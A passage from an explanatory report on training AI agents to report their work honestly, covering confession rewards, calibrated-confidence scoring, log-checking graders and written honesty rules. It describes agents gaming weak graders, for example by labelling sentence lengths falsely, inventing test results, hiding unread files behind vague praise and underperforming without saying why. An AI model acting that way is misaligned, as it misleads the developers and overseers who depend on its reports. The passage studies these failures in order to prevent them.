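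Extending the reward to ordinary tasks creates a conflict between honesty and effort. Suppose success earns 1, and a false claim of success also earns 1 if the grader misses it, which happens 30% of the time. A false claim therefore earns 0.3 on average, and admitting failure has to earn more than that. If an admission earns 0.4, an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task can expect 0.46 from trying and then reporting honestly, or 0.4 from giving up at once. The difference is only 0.06, so even a small penalty for long runs would teach the agent to give up. A better grader lets the developer set a lower reward for admissions, which gives the agent more reason to try.

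### Confessions with their own reward

Another approach is to have the model report its failures in a separate message from the one meant to please the user. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 to write a second message, a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

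In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those cases.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that even when a model can fool the grader of its main answer, honesty is still the easier way to earn the reward for its confession. In their example, a real solution to a coding task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool its grader half the time. But an honest confession can point to the exact line of code where the model cheated, and if that convinces the grader more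 than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

OpenAI tested the argument with a judge model that was poor at counting. The main task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, which is itself a form of false self-report, and the judge increasingly accepted these labels. The same weak judge graded the model's confessions, yet they became more honest during training, until the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

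Most of the unconfessed failures came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, so confessions seem best suited to cases where the model has the relevant information but leaves it out of its report. Greenblatt's experience suggests that overselling is often such a case, since the models admitted unfinished work as soon as he asked. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly in its confession but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. In one test that gave the model a reason to perform badly on purpose, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't give the reason.

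OpenAI describes the experiments as small and presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it. A developer who reads "All tests pass" is still misled if the confession goes to an internal log. A product could show her the confession beside the closing message, but the company would then have to avoid training on her reaction. If she rated short, reassuring confessions higher and those ratings became a reward, training would put the same pressure on the confession as on the original message.

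### Scoring stated confidence

With a reward that depends only on whether an answer is right, a model loses nothing by guessing or by sounding certain. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies this incentive to guess as a key limitation of such rewards. The method introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence with each answer and rewards it for both accuracy and calibration. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one version of the reward, which subtracts the Brier score's squared error:

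reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *a* of being right, the average reward is *a*² − (*p* − *a*)². The second term disappears when the model states its true chance of being right, and the first grows as its answers improve. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70%, and about 0.43 if it states 95%. A reward for correctness alone would give it 0.70 either way.

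The same work lets a system decline to answer whenever the stated confidence is below a chosen threshold. A user with a lot at stake could set a higher threshold than one who only wants ideas.

For agents, the outcome may come long after the statement. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model to state its confidence at every step and scored each figure against whether the whole task succeeded. In a simulated household, this reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. In separate training on recorded shopping tasks, six formulas for scoring confidence worked about equally well, while rewarding only task performance left the model's confidence close to useless.

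The trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That limits its value to a developer who has one finished change and wants to know whether it worked. Hathidara trained each version of the household agent only once, so the differences between versions could partly be luck.

Scoring rules also need a numerical probability, but agents usually write phrases like "I'm confident this is ready to ship". A developer could set *p* to the probability that readers infer from the phrase. If a survey found that readers took "confident" to mean 90%, the model would lose reward for using the word to describe work that succeeds 60% of the time. Developers would still need a reliable way to judge whether the work succeeded, which is hardest to get on the tasks where Greenblatt saw the most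 overselling.

### Graders that read the record

A grader with access to the log could have caught the false delivery claim in the audio task. Huang and colleagues describe a similar repair for a task in which an agent had to archive certain files before deleting them. The original scoring program could pass an agent that had also made an archive nobody asked for. The repaired program compared the complete file system with the expected result and checked the history of the agent's actions. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether models trained this way reported their work more honestly. To reward a truthful report, a program that checks actions must also compare them with the agent's closing message.

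The judge in OverclaimBench already makes such a comparison, but its definition of reading is too lenient for a training reward. An agent could run a search that returned one distinctive line from every file, claim to have read them all, and earn full reward. A training grader should measure how much of each file the agent received, and the developer should keep a different measure out of training to check whether the improvement is real.

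Smyth and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they think graders reward, including when a grader favours completion over honesty. Checking claims against records leaves less room for this, and it works well for file counts and test results. For a claim such as "this design will scale", the log may contain nothing useful, so a confession or a scored confidence estimate would be more practical. The published results come from different models and tests, so they don't establish which remedy reduces overclaiming most.

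### Written rules on honesty

Developers also set targets in prose. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic forbids even white lies, as well as intentionally misleading people with true statements. It also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and any mistakes it made. In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI prohibited intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also asked models to be open about their confidence, capabilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user might find them surprising or consequential.

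The Model Spec is close to consumer law here because it refers to both a reasonable user and materiality. The constitution is stricter about small falsehoods. Under either document, the vagueness of "thorough" would not excuse "I did a thorough review" if the model used the word to hide 16 unread files.

Both, however, define their main prohibitions by intention, so those prohibitions may not cover an agent that writes "All tests pass" out of habit. The broader requests for openness about actions cover this case better, so a grader should apply those.

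### A strict target or a tolerant one

Under a strict target, the model loses reward for every overstatement, whether or not it misleads anyone. This rule is simple to explain and needs no surveys. It also doesn't let the model decide which exaggerations are harmless.

Penalizing all overstatements equally can train a model to drop harmless flourishes but keep its lies. Suppose a message contains five flourishes, such as "a robust solution", and one invented test result. Each of the six overstatements loses 0.1. The invented result gains 0.4 in approval, and the flourishes gain none. Removing all five flourishes raises the reward by 0.5, but removing the invented result lowers it by 0.3, so training would produce a plainer message with the same lie. A strict target could also encourage empty hedging.

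A tolerant target permits warmth and concentrates penalties on statements that mislead people. If the developer exempts all vague language, however, training encourages the model to make its exaggerations vague, as the "thorough review" example shows. Critics of the puffery defence see the same weakness in it. The exemption should therefore depend on what readers believe, so that the model can still say "Happy to help!" but loses reward for calling a review "thorough" when the word hides the fact that it left files unread.

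The tolerant target is better with that condition, but it should not tolerate false statements about the work, even trivial ones. A written ban on false statements will have little effect if they gain more approval than they lose. Every false claim therefore needs a penalty larger than its gain, with further penalties for claims that could do serious harm. Suppose a grader catches only half of false claims. If falsely claiming to have opened the files in alphabetical order gains 0.01, a penalty of 0.05 is enough. An invented test result that gains 0.4 needs a penalty of more than 0.8.
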